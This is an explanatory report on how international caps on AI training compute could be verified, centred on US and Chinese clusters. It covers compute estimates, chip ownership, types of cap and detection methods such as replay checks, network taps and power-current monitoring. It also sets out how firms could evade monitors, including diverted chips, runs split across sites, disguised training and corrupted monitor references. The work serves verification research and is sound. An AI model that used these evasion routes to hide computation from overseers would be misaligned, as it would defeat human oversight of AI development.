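# Verifying limits on AI training inside the United States and China, where private firms run the largest clusters

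## The firms, the governments and the proposal to limit training

Developers train an AI model by running software that processes very large amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output improves. Training the most capable models takes warehouses full of specialized chips, and a handful of private companies, most of them American, own most of those chips. One way to slow the development of such models would be a training cap, an agreed limit on the computation used in training, set per model, per group of machines or per period. If countries agreed to a cap, someone independent of both the company and its government would need to confirm that the company was complying. As of December 2026, there is no such cap and no body that could check one.

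### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It equals the number of chips, times the operations each chip can perform per second, times the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice, times the length of the training run in seconds.

OpenAI trains and runs models at a site in Abilene, Texas. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's database of AI hardware, estimates that the site's chips have a combined top speed of about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second in a coarse, 8-bit number format. If every chip worked on one model for 90 days at a third of that speed, the run would take roughly 5 × 10²⁷ operations. The 90 days and the one-third are assumptions. Verification is difficult in large part because outsiders do not know the real values.

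Compute attracts regulators because it is physical. Someone has to buy the chips, house them and power them, and a developer can calculate the total for a run before anyone has tested the finished model. Compute has also risen along with capability. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used for the most notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year since 2010, and links that growth to chatbots, image generation and protein structure prediction.

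Training compute is an imperfect stand-in for capability. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 and does about as well on several benchmarks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which credits pruning and better selection of the training data. The gap in parameters may overstate the gap in compute, since a small model trained on a great deal of data can use as much compute as a larger one trained on less. Still, better data means more capability from each operation, so a cap fixed in FLOP would probably allow stronger models every year.

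### Who does what in a large cluster

A cluster is a set of AI chips linked closely enough to work on one training run. Several companies are usually involved in building and running one. For the Stargate cluster in Abilene, Texas, Nvidia designed the chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of almost every leading AI chip, made them. Crusoe, an infrastructure company, built the site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them as the tenant.

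Hyperscalers are companies that own very large data centers and rent out computing power. In the United States they are Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Meta, though Meta keeps its machines mostly for itself. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, are companies that train the most capable models. Epoch AI notes that most frontier labs do not own the chips they use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rents nearly all of its computing power. Google is the exception because it designs and owns its chips. It runs a frontier lab on some of them and rents others to outside customers, including Anthropic.

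Rival AI companies can share a data center. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceXAI (the former xAI, now part of SpaceX) owns the chips at Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, and shares them with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Because one data center can run many jobs for several customers, its size does not show the size of any single training run or model.

This division of labor also spreads the evidence among several parties. The site operator knows how much power the halls draw, and the chip owner has records of which customer had which machines and for how long. Ordinarily, perhaps only the tenant can fully explain what the machines were computing. An inspector checking whether a training run broke a cap would probably need all three to cooperate, and their contracts with one another were not written with inspections in mind.

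Visiting only the famous labs would not be enough either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to recommendation systems, smaller developers, other companies' cloud workloads and the like. The share outside these labs may shrink quickly, because OpenAI and Anthropic are adding capacity faster than the industry as a whole.

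### Where the computing power is

Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the highest rated speed of one Nvidia H100 chip in 8-bit arithmetic. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide.

According to Epoch AI, private companies' share of AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, because companies expanded their clusters by a factor of 2.7 a year while governments and universities expanded theirs by a factor of 1.8. Government and military clusters make up part of the remaining fifth, and any scheme built around companies might miss them. Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers held 71% of all AI compute in late 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world's total.

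The United States leads China by a wide margin on every measure, but the size of China's share depends on what one counts. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes customs records and domestic production figures, which suggest that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same analysis, adds that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026 and that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. That share is higher than China's share of compute because Chinese companies have to rely more on slower chips.

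Measured by ownership, China's share is lower. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's total at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). But that count leaves out chips smuggled past American export controls and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of everything China had, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the median is right, China had around two million in all, or a tenth of the world's total, which agrees with the customs figure. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, judges that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. For verification, the width of Epoch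 AI's range matters more than its median, because it leaves uncertain whether more than a million H100-equivalents are in the country where a cap would most need checking.

The largest single sites are also American. The table compares the two largest for which Epoch AI's directory gives both measures with Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the Horinger figures from satellite images of the campus's cooling equipment. IT power is the electricity available to the computing hardware alone.

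| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | Probably many customers | 81,000 | up to 286 MW |

Horinger is among the largest AI data centers in China. Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. Their 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000.

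The largest site by power is the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* states that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time, so the order of the top three is uncertain. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) lists three Chinese sites among the roughly sixty largest in July 2026.

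These figures go out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the highest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The public data also have large gaps. Even after an expansion in September 2026, the directory behind these figures covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### Why the suppliers would have to accept a limit themselves

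A supplier state is one whose companies or laws control a hard-to-replace step in making advanced AI chips. The United States is the main supplier state in this report. China is a supplier state for its own chips, but on a much smaller scale. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China and other rivals since 2022 and tightened the rules in each of the next three years. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework that capped chip exports to most countries. The framework, since withdrawn, did not limit what American companies could train in the United States.

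A government subject to such a rule can call it discriminatory, since very large training runs, if dangerous, are also dangerous in the United States. Critics have made the same complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognized five states as nuclear powers and barred its other members from acquiring the bomb. India has refused to join it on those grounds. A supplier can answer that it is withholding chips from particular rivals for military reasons, and that no country owes its rivals the means to arm. That is a reasonable defense of an export control. It is a much weaker defense when the supplier asks the whole world to accept limits because advanced AI threatens everyone, since the supplier's own companies could create the same danger.

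A training cap that also binds the suppliers removes the most obvious part of the complaint, though not all of it. The same limit would still affect firms unequally. On the estimates above, a run that takes a month at Abilene would take about a year at Horinger, so a cap at that level would restrain OpenAI immediately but barely affect Huawei's customers for now, and American negotiators would notice the difference. Latecomers could say that a cap preserves the lead of companies that have already trained models above it.

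All of this assumes that the supplier keeps its word and that other states can tell whether it does. At present they can see little beyond a site's capacity. Satellite images and building permits show roughly how much power it could draw, but not what its chips are computing or how heavily they are used. A state that gave up its claim to chips in exchange for an American promise of restraint would be trusting the government with the most to gain from breaking that promise. The Americans would have the same worry about China, because the uncounted chips are there.

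### The inspectorate, the host government and the firm

Any inspection would involve three parties. The inspectorate, which does not exist yet, would be the international body that checks compliance. The host government is that of the country where a cluster is located or where the company running it is based. The firm is the company that owns or rents the chips, or operates the building.

Treaties bind states, so Oracle and Huawei cannot sign one, and a promise by their governments does not by itself oblige either company to admit inspectors or hand over logs. The host government would have to turn the promise into domestic law, with duties for companies and penalties for refusing. It would then pass on what it learned in a declaration, which is a formal statement to the inspectorate of what clusters exist and what they are used for. The inspectorate's rights against a company would therefore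 depend on that law and on the government's willingness to enforce it against some of the country's most valuable companies.

A cluster may fall under more than one government. Grunewald recounts that Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore with close ties to China, spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers and rented them to Chinese customers, including Alibaba. An agreement between only Washington and Beijing would leave it unclear who had to declare such machines, and a third government would control the building that housed them.

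### Diplomacy in 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to support international work on technical and political tools for controlling the pace of the most advanced automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic then officially endorsed the appeal, which did not propose a specific limit. Skeptics raised an objection that recurs throughout this debate, that the United States could slow its own companies but could not be sure China was doing the same.

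By mid-September, fear of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming meeting between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). After a summit that month, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

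The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI under human control. The most specific result was a US government statement that both leaders believed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how that would work.

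None of these steps capped training or gave anyone the right to inspect a data center. Work on how such checks might operate is happening mostly outside government. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in late November, describes several approaches but cautions that they differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing, with government and industry involved.

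## What a training cap limits and what compliance has to show

Inspectors would need different information depending on whether a training cap applies to a single run, a cluster, or everything a firm or country trains over a period.

### Three kinds of cap

A per-run cap limits the number of operations (FLOP) that may be used to train one model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require inspectors' approval for runs above 10²². *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that only four give a number for the cap. The draft treaty sets it at 10²⁴, Al Ramiah and colleagues chose 10²⁵, and Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre both chose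 10²⁷. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, which is about 500 times the strictest cap and half the loosest.

To check a per-run cap, the inspectorate would have to know which computations, wherever they took place, went into the same model and add them up.

A cap per cluster limits how fast a set of linked chips can compute. Miotti and colleagues would set it at 10¹⁹ operations per second and Aguirre at 10²⁰, roughly the 16-bit speed of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. The Abilene site's capacity is about ten times the higher limit. This cap is the easiest to check because inspectors would only need to count the chips and see how they are connected. But it applies whatever the chips are computing, so it would also break up large clusters that only serve customers.

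A speed limit restricts the size of a training run only indirectly, because the total also depends on how long a developer is willing to wait. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. In nine months, a cluster at the limit of 10¹⁹ operations per second, achieving 40% of its top speed, would perform about 10²⁶ operations. A firm or government evading a treaty might accept a longer run and exceed that total.

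The third option is a cap on all the training a firm or country does over a set period, such as a year. Koopmanschap and Barten list no thresholds of this kind. Such a cap would cover the many experiments that precede a final run, which a per-run cap mostly misses. But the inspectorate would need an account of every machine the firm used, including rented ones, and of how much of that use was training.

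Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (range 1.25 to 2.2 million). Roughly half of its compute that year went to research and training and half to serving users. At 40% utilization, a fleet of that size could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ 16-bit operations a year. A developer that mislabeled 1% of those operations as serving users would hide 2 × 10²⁶ operations of training.

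Negotiators could combine these limits. Scher and colleagues pair their cap on each training run with a rule that any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared and monitored facility. They chose 16 partly because of how long a training run would take an evader with that many chips. In 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. *The Closing Window* (2026) adopts the same basic design.

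### Counting the operations

There are two common ways to count. One starts from the hardware, as in the Abilene estimate, and multiplies chips, peak speed, utilization (the fraction of that speed the chips achieve) and time. The other starts from the model. For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token (a word or piece of a word), the approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

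Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP).

Hardware-based and model-based counts of training compute rarely agree exactly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, compared them for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. It recommends that developers report both. This would help an inspectorate because the chip owner has many of the hardware figures, while the lab has the model's. A lab that wanted to understate a run would have to make its false records consistent with the owner's.

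Even honest figures can leave it unclear whether a run exceeded the cap. A run that comes to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by one method could come to 1.1 × 10²⁶ by the other, so a cap of 10²⁶ would need a stated margin or a rule about which count applies. European regulators already allow an error of 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

The same month of work can also produce two different totals depending on the number format, because many chips do twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses the higher of the raw count and its 16-bit equivalent, so a developer can't choose the lower one. For now, either count would depend largely on company records, because no meters built into the chips yet meet the standard a treaty would need (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI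 Compute*, 2026).

### How small a diversion matters

Suppose a firm declares a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about that of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

The whole cluster reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If the firm secretly assigns 5% of the chips to a prohibited run while the rest do permitted work, those 5,000 chips deliver 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. They need about 58 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and 579 days to reach 10²⁶. The table extends the calculation to other caps and to a smaller diversion.

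| Chips used | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 5,000 | 6 days | 58 days | 579 days | 16 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |

The level of the cap therefore determines how small a diversion inspectors must be able to detect, and how fast. With a cap of 10²⁶, inspectors could overlook the 5,000 chips for a year and still stop the run before it broke the limit. With a cap of 10²⁵, an inspector who came every three months could arrive after the run was over. At 10²⁴, even a weekly visit might be too late. Similarly, how often nuclear inspectors must check depends partly on "breakout time", the time a state would need to build a weapon.

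Percentages can mislead because fleets have grown so large. Five percent of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 is about 87,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in roughly 34 days. An inspectorate could account for 95% of such a firm's computing, which would be a good result in many audits, and still miss a run of that size.

Progress in training methods makes verification harder over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. To hold capability at the level a 10²⁶ run achieves today, negotiators would have to lower the cap to about 10²⁵ within two years. The 5,000 diverted chips would then reach the cap in 64 days instead of 579. This is why the draft treaty also restricts research into better algorithms, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

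A low cap leaves more room for error about which models are dangerous, but a high one is far easier to verify. Arms control negotiators have sometimes favored limits that inspectors could check. For example, the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear explosions because they were hard to detect.

### Runs that strain the definition

Developers already train some models across several clusters, so a prohibited run need not be the single job on one cluster assumed so far. Google used several clusters to train Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Suppose four sites with four owners each contribute 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to one model. Each owner can truthfully declare a job below a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, even though the model has used 1.2 × 10²⁶ in total. The developer would have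 to report that total, and each site's declaration would have to identify the run it served, so that inspectors could match the declarations to the total.

A developer could evade a cap per cluster by splitting a run across linked sites, unless the definition of "cluster" includes them. Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are in machines connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work on a job together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with as few as 5,000 chips might jointly carry out a large run. Nobody knows how well this would work at the largest scale under concealment. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led from the University of Oxford, assume for planning purposes that it will work with little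 loss of efficiency. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, which is sensible for a treaty meant to last.

Reinforcement learning raises a different problem because it can look like ordinary use of a model. The model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful behavior more likely. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which to an outsider looks like answering customers.

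AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing itself, is an extreme example. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and learning from it took about 10¹¹. An inspector who counted only the learning, or who applied the 6 × parameters × tokens formula only to the tokens the model learned from, would miss more than 99% of the compute.

Erben and colleagues would count any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, or that produces training material dependent on the model's current state. This includes AlphaGo Zero's games against itself but excludes a general collection of AI-written text that any developer could reuse. The European guidelines are broader and count the generation of synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The broader rule looks safer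 for a treaty, because under the narrower one a lab could use enormous amounts of compute to generate training data with one model and declare only the training of a second model on that data. However, the broader rule would require inspectors to trace where training data came from, sometimes across companies.

Further training of an existing model is easier to define, but counting it requires long-term records. If each run counts separately, a lab can train a model to just below the cap, stop, and start again from the result. A running total for each model prevents this, but the inspectorate then has to know the model's full training history, including any training by another company.

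Models that already exist when a treaty begins are hard to fit under a training cap. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download the parameters of many of them. Scher and colleagues therefore set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on additional training. European rules use a relative test. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that someone who modifies a model usually takes on its developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A relative test would be a weak treaty limit because a third of a very large run is still very large, and a developer could stay under the threshold by taking several smaller steps.

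Finally, a firm can train abroad. Under the draft treaty, each government must prevent excessive training by "any entity within its jurisdiction". In a case like Megaspeed's, where several governments could claim jurisdiction, each might assume that another is checking. The simplest remedy is to have the run declared by both the government of the country where the machines are located and the home government of the firm using them. Duplicate reports cause no problem under a per-run cap, as long as inspectors can tell that they describe the same run.

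A national cap is harder to apply to a run on chips rented abroad, because the treaty would have to say which country's allowance the run uses up. If it counted against the country where the chips are, firms could train against other countries' allowances. Counting it against the user's home country fits the purpose better, but the count would then depend on customer records held by the foreign companies that rent out the chips. If the host country never joined the treaty, only the firm's own government would be required to report anything.

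### True declarations and complete ones

A declaration can be incorrect, because it states something false, or incomplete, because it leaves something out. A firm that reports a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP as 9 × 10²⁵ has made an incorrect declaration. If it reports nine runs accurately but conceals a tenth, its declaration is incomplete, and no amount of checking the nine will reveal the missing run.

Correctness is easier to check than completeness because the inspectorate has a specific claim about a known machine. It can compare the two counts, ask for records or interview staff. If a run was left out of the declaration, there may be nothing to examine. The run could be on a declared cluster, disguised as service to customers, or at a site nobody declared.

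Harack and colleagues describe this as an uneven burden of proof. A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but showing that it lacks one is much harder. It can give a convincing account of one research team's work without being able to show that no other team exists. It can publish a law against large training runs and point to prosecutions without proving that it has given no secret order to the contrary. Innocent states have this difficulty too, so a failure to prove the negative is poor evidence of cheating.

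Harack and colleagues identify three ways to help verify that no secret training run has taken place. First, verification starts from declarations, which replace a vague denial with a limited list of claims. Second, separate efforts look for omissions and inconsistencies, and the risk of discovery may deter some cheating. Third, computing power is finite, so the more of it inspectors can account for, the less remains for a secret run.

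Scher and Thiergart propose applying this last idea to chip-hours, each of which is one chip available for one hour. An operator would keep a register of what its chips did, let inspectors verify the entries, and then show that too few unverified hours remained for a violation. In the example above, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, and the cluster has 876 million available in a year. To rule out such a run within the year, inspectors could leave no more than about 8% of the hours unverified. For a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit is 0.8%. For a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, the limits for the two caps are about 0.45% and 0.045%, respectively.

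These percentages are stricter than necessary if the unexplained hours are scattered in small blocks, since a training run needs many chips working together for long stretches. They could be too lenient if a developer got more than 40% of peak speed from its chips, because it would then need fewer hours. An inspectorate would have to decide how much doubt to accept. George Shultz, then US secretary of state, testified in 1988 that no verification is absolute, and defended a missile treaty with the Soviet Union on the grounds that its layers of checks were good enough.

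Chip-hour accounting also depends on a reliable list of chips. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that secret chip production could make the accounting misleading, though money and engineers committed to known factories can't be used in hidden ones. Smuggling into China is the more immediate concern. Epoch AI's range for the number of smuggled chips includes one million. At the speed and utilization assumed here, that many undeclared chips working together would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days.

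## Checking what a declared cluster is used for

Once the inspectorate knows where a cluster is and what its owner claims to run there, it has to establish that the firm did the work it declared and that the cluster did no other sizeable work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate goals, which correspond to the correctness and completeness of the declaration.

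If all the methods described below worked, a check might go like this:

1. The firm declares every job on the cluster, with the number of chips and the start and end times. For training jobs it adds the number of parameters and tokens.
2. During a run, the firm saves the model's state at regular intervals and sends the inspectorate a hash of each saved file. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing the file changes the code, so the firm can't quietly rewrite its records later.
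3. Inspectors choose stretches of the run at random, and machines they trust repeat the computation.
4. Instruments on the network cables and power supply measure how busy the cluster was. Inspectors compare the result with the total for the declared jobs.
5. The firm explains any gap, or the inspectorate opens an investigation.

So far researchers have tested only parts of this sequence.

### Re-running part of a training run

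Training is well suited to spot checks because each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. Anyone who has the code, the parameters at one point in the run and the next batches of data can repeat the steps that follow and compare the result with the firm's.

*SciCheck* (2026) describes a system for checking training runs that scientists submit. The scientist divides the run into segments with a fixed number of steps. For each segment, the scientist saves the model's full state at the start, a list of the data batches used and the parameters at the end, and publishes a hash of these records. A random number generated after the hash is published determines which segments the checker re-runs, so the scientist can't prepare only those. The checker measures how far the new parameters are from the recorded ones, relative to how far the parameters moved during the segment.

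A small sample is enough to catch widespread fabrication. If a firm had invented 5% of its segments, 60 random checks would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, however long the run was. Sampling is much less likely to catch a discrepancy confined to one segment. In a run of 10,000 segments, 60 checks would find it less than 1% of the time. Inspectors would probably also want to compare how far the parameters moved in every segment, since undeclared training should usually cause an unusually large jump.

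The records need a lot of storage, because one saved state of a very large model takes up several terabytes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reduces the amount stored by dividing both the training steps and the layers of the model into blocks. The developer records only what passes between blocks, and the checker recomputes everything inside them.

A harder problem is that an honest re-run rarely gives exactly the same numbers. Chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding. According to *OVIG* (2026), this makes exact replay difficult in training systems built for speed, and techniques that improve reproducibility can raise costs or alter the training itself. Inspectors would therefore have to accept small differences, and a firm might try to forge records that stay within that margin. Baker and colleagues list better tests for such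 records as an open research problem.

For this check, the firm has to hand over its most valuable secrets, including its code, data and parameters. Inspectors get strong evidence about the declared run but none about anything else the chips did, because nobody logged it.

### Recording network traffic

Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly. Baker and colleagues propose using network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, to log a random sample of the data passing between racks, servers or individual chips. Inspectors would then check whether the declared jobs explain that traffic. In principle this addresses both goals, because an undeclared job would produce traffic that no declared job accounts for.

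Both sides have to trust the tap. The firm will worry that it contains hidden spying functions, and the inspectorate will worry that the firm has tampered with it. Baker and colleagues suggest using a simple, public design that both sides examine, putting the devices in tamper-evident cases, and taking apart a random sample.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. The taps compute hashes of everything that enters or leaves. An auditor can then pick a hash and require the firm to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The inspectorate never holds the traffic, and the firm can't substitute different data later.

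Taps at a cluster's boundary are easier to install than taps on its thousands of internal links. But a training run inside one cluster can go on for weeks while sending very little data out, so boundary taps would need to be combined with some measure of how busy the chips were.

### Measuring power and current

AI chips already report their own power use, temperature and activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used these readings to tell training from other work. Their method was about 98% accurate overall but detected the hardest disguised workload only 43% of the time. The operator also controls the software that supplies the readings, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that an operator could forge them or replay old ones.

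Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the cables supplying current to one Nvidia H200 chip. Their software used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. It detected the hardest disguise 48–88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time after they added a rule designed for that disguise.

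A verifier who recognizes training still needs to know how much of it took place. Every operation uses energy, so a trusted power meter puts some limit on the computation a firm could hide. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that this limit is loose on Nvidia A100 chips. The energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5 between number formats and by a factor of almost two depending on the values being multiplied. An honest job made of energy-intensive operations can therefore use as much energy as a more efficient version of the same job plus hidden work.

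In the worst case, a meter could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the chip's full capacity, even when inspectors knew the number format of the declared work. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format. In its own trials, the team hid 41%. Re-running the declared work lowers the worst case to 34%, but only if inspectors also know the chip's clock speed, and no method of checking it is ready for use. Lowering the worst case to 5.9%, the lowest figure, requires further assumptions, including that any hidden work resembles one of two AI workloads the team measured.

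For the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, which has a peak capacity of about 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations a year, 5.9% is 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations. If the single-chip result also held for a whole site, which nobody has shown, a year of metering could not rule out a training run above a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Power use also rises and falls in a regular cycle during most large training runs, because the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results roughly once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this cycle even when its timing drifts. In simulated data, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A meter that takes two readings a second would be enough.

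The most effective concealment method found in the study hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings, but only 13% of runs using it escaped detection over a full day. It also required about 93% more computation to train a model equally well, a serious drawback for anyone trying to train a strong model on a small number of hidden chips. The evidence comes entirely from simulation, and other repetitive work can also trigger the detector. The detector is of little use where a firm has permission to train, because permitted training has the same rhythm as prohibited training.

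### Kimpson's test on one chip

The classifiers described so far learn from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) instead tests software that learns what the permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so inspectors do not have to anticipate every form of cheating.

Kimpson clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The permitted work was idling and inference with a small language model. The prohibited work was training, done openly or hidden by one of five evasion strategies. Software divided the recordings into five-second windows and scored each by how much it differed from a reference recording of the permitted work. Kimpson used a separate recording of permitted work to set the score at which a window counted as suspicious. The monitor raised an alarm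 when three of five consecutive windows were suspicious.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training hidden by each of the five strategies. In a continuous test, Kimpson inserted training episodes lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes into permitted inference. The monitor detected all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

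These results depended on a sound reference. When Kimpson left idling out of both recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, which inspectors would notice immediately. A corrupted reference was more dangerous, because if some training ran while inspectors recorded supposedly permitted work, the monitor could later miss hidden training and raise no alarm on permitted work. Training in 5% of the recording that set the alarm level was enough to hide one type of run completely.

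An honest mistake could have the same effect. In one configuration, the recording used to set the alarm level included idling, but the recording used to train the software on normal activity did not. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

Kimpson concludes that inspectors must control the reference recording and regularly test the monitor with known examples of prohibited work. Those examples have to resemble permitted work closely, since a damaged monitor may still catch obvious training. The recording also has to cover several days, because a rougher version of the check, using a reference from a single day, flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

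A training cap is also harder to check this way, because a firm allowed to train below the cap would have that training in its reference. In Kimpson's tests, once one common kind of training made up 7% of the reference, the monitor no longer flagged a separate run of that kind. The method in its present form therefore suits clusters declared for inference only.

### From one chip to 100,000

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is tolerable on a single chip. At the same rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day, or three every second. For the site to average one a day, each sensor would have to go about 270 years between false alarms.

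The alarm rate is very uncertain because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and served a model for only 28 minutes. The monitor raised no alarms in those 28 minutes, but Kimpson calculates that the true rate during inference could be as high as 6.3 an hour.

Inspectors could investigate only when many chips are in alarm at once. The upper end of Kimpson's estimate is that the monitor spent about 0.1% of the time in alarm on permitted work. At that rate, around 100 of the 100,000 chips might be in alarm by chance at any moment, while a hidden run on 5,000 chips would set off thousands together. If false alarms on different chips were unrelated, a site-wide threshold of, say, 1,000 simultaneous alarms could easily separate the two cases.

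They may well be related. A software update or a new customer's model could change the current in every chip at once, and every monitor would flag the change as undeclared work. An alarm means only that the chip is doing something outside its reference. In Kimpson's test, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared but ordinary non-AI computing.

Several other features of a large site were missing from the laboratory:

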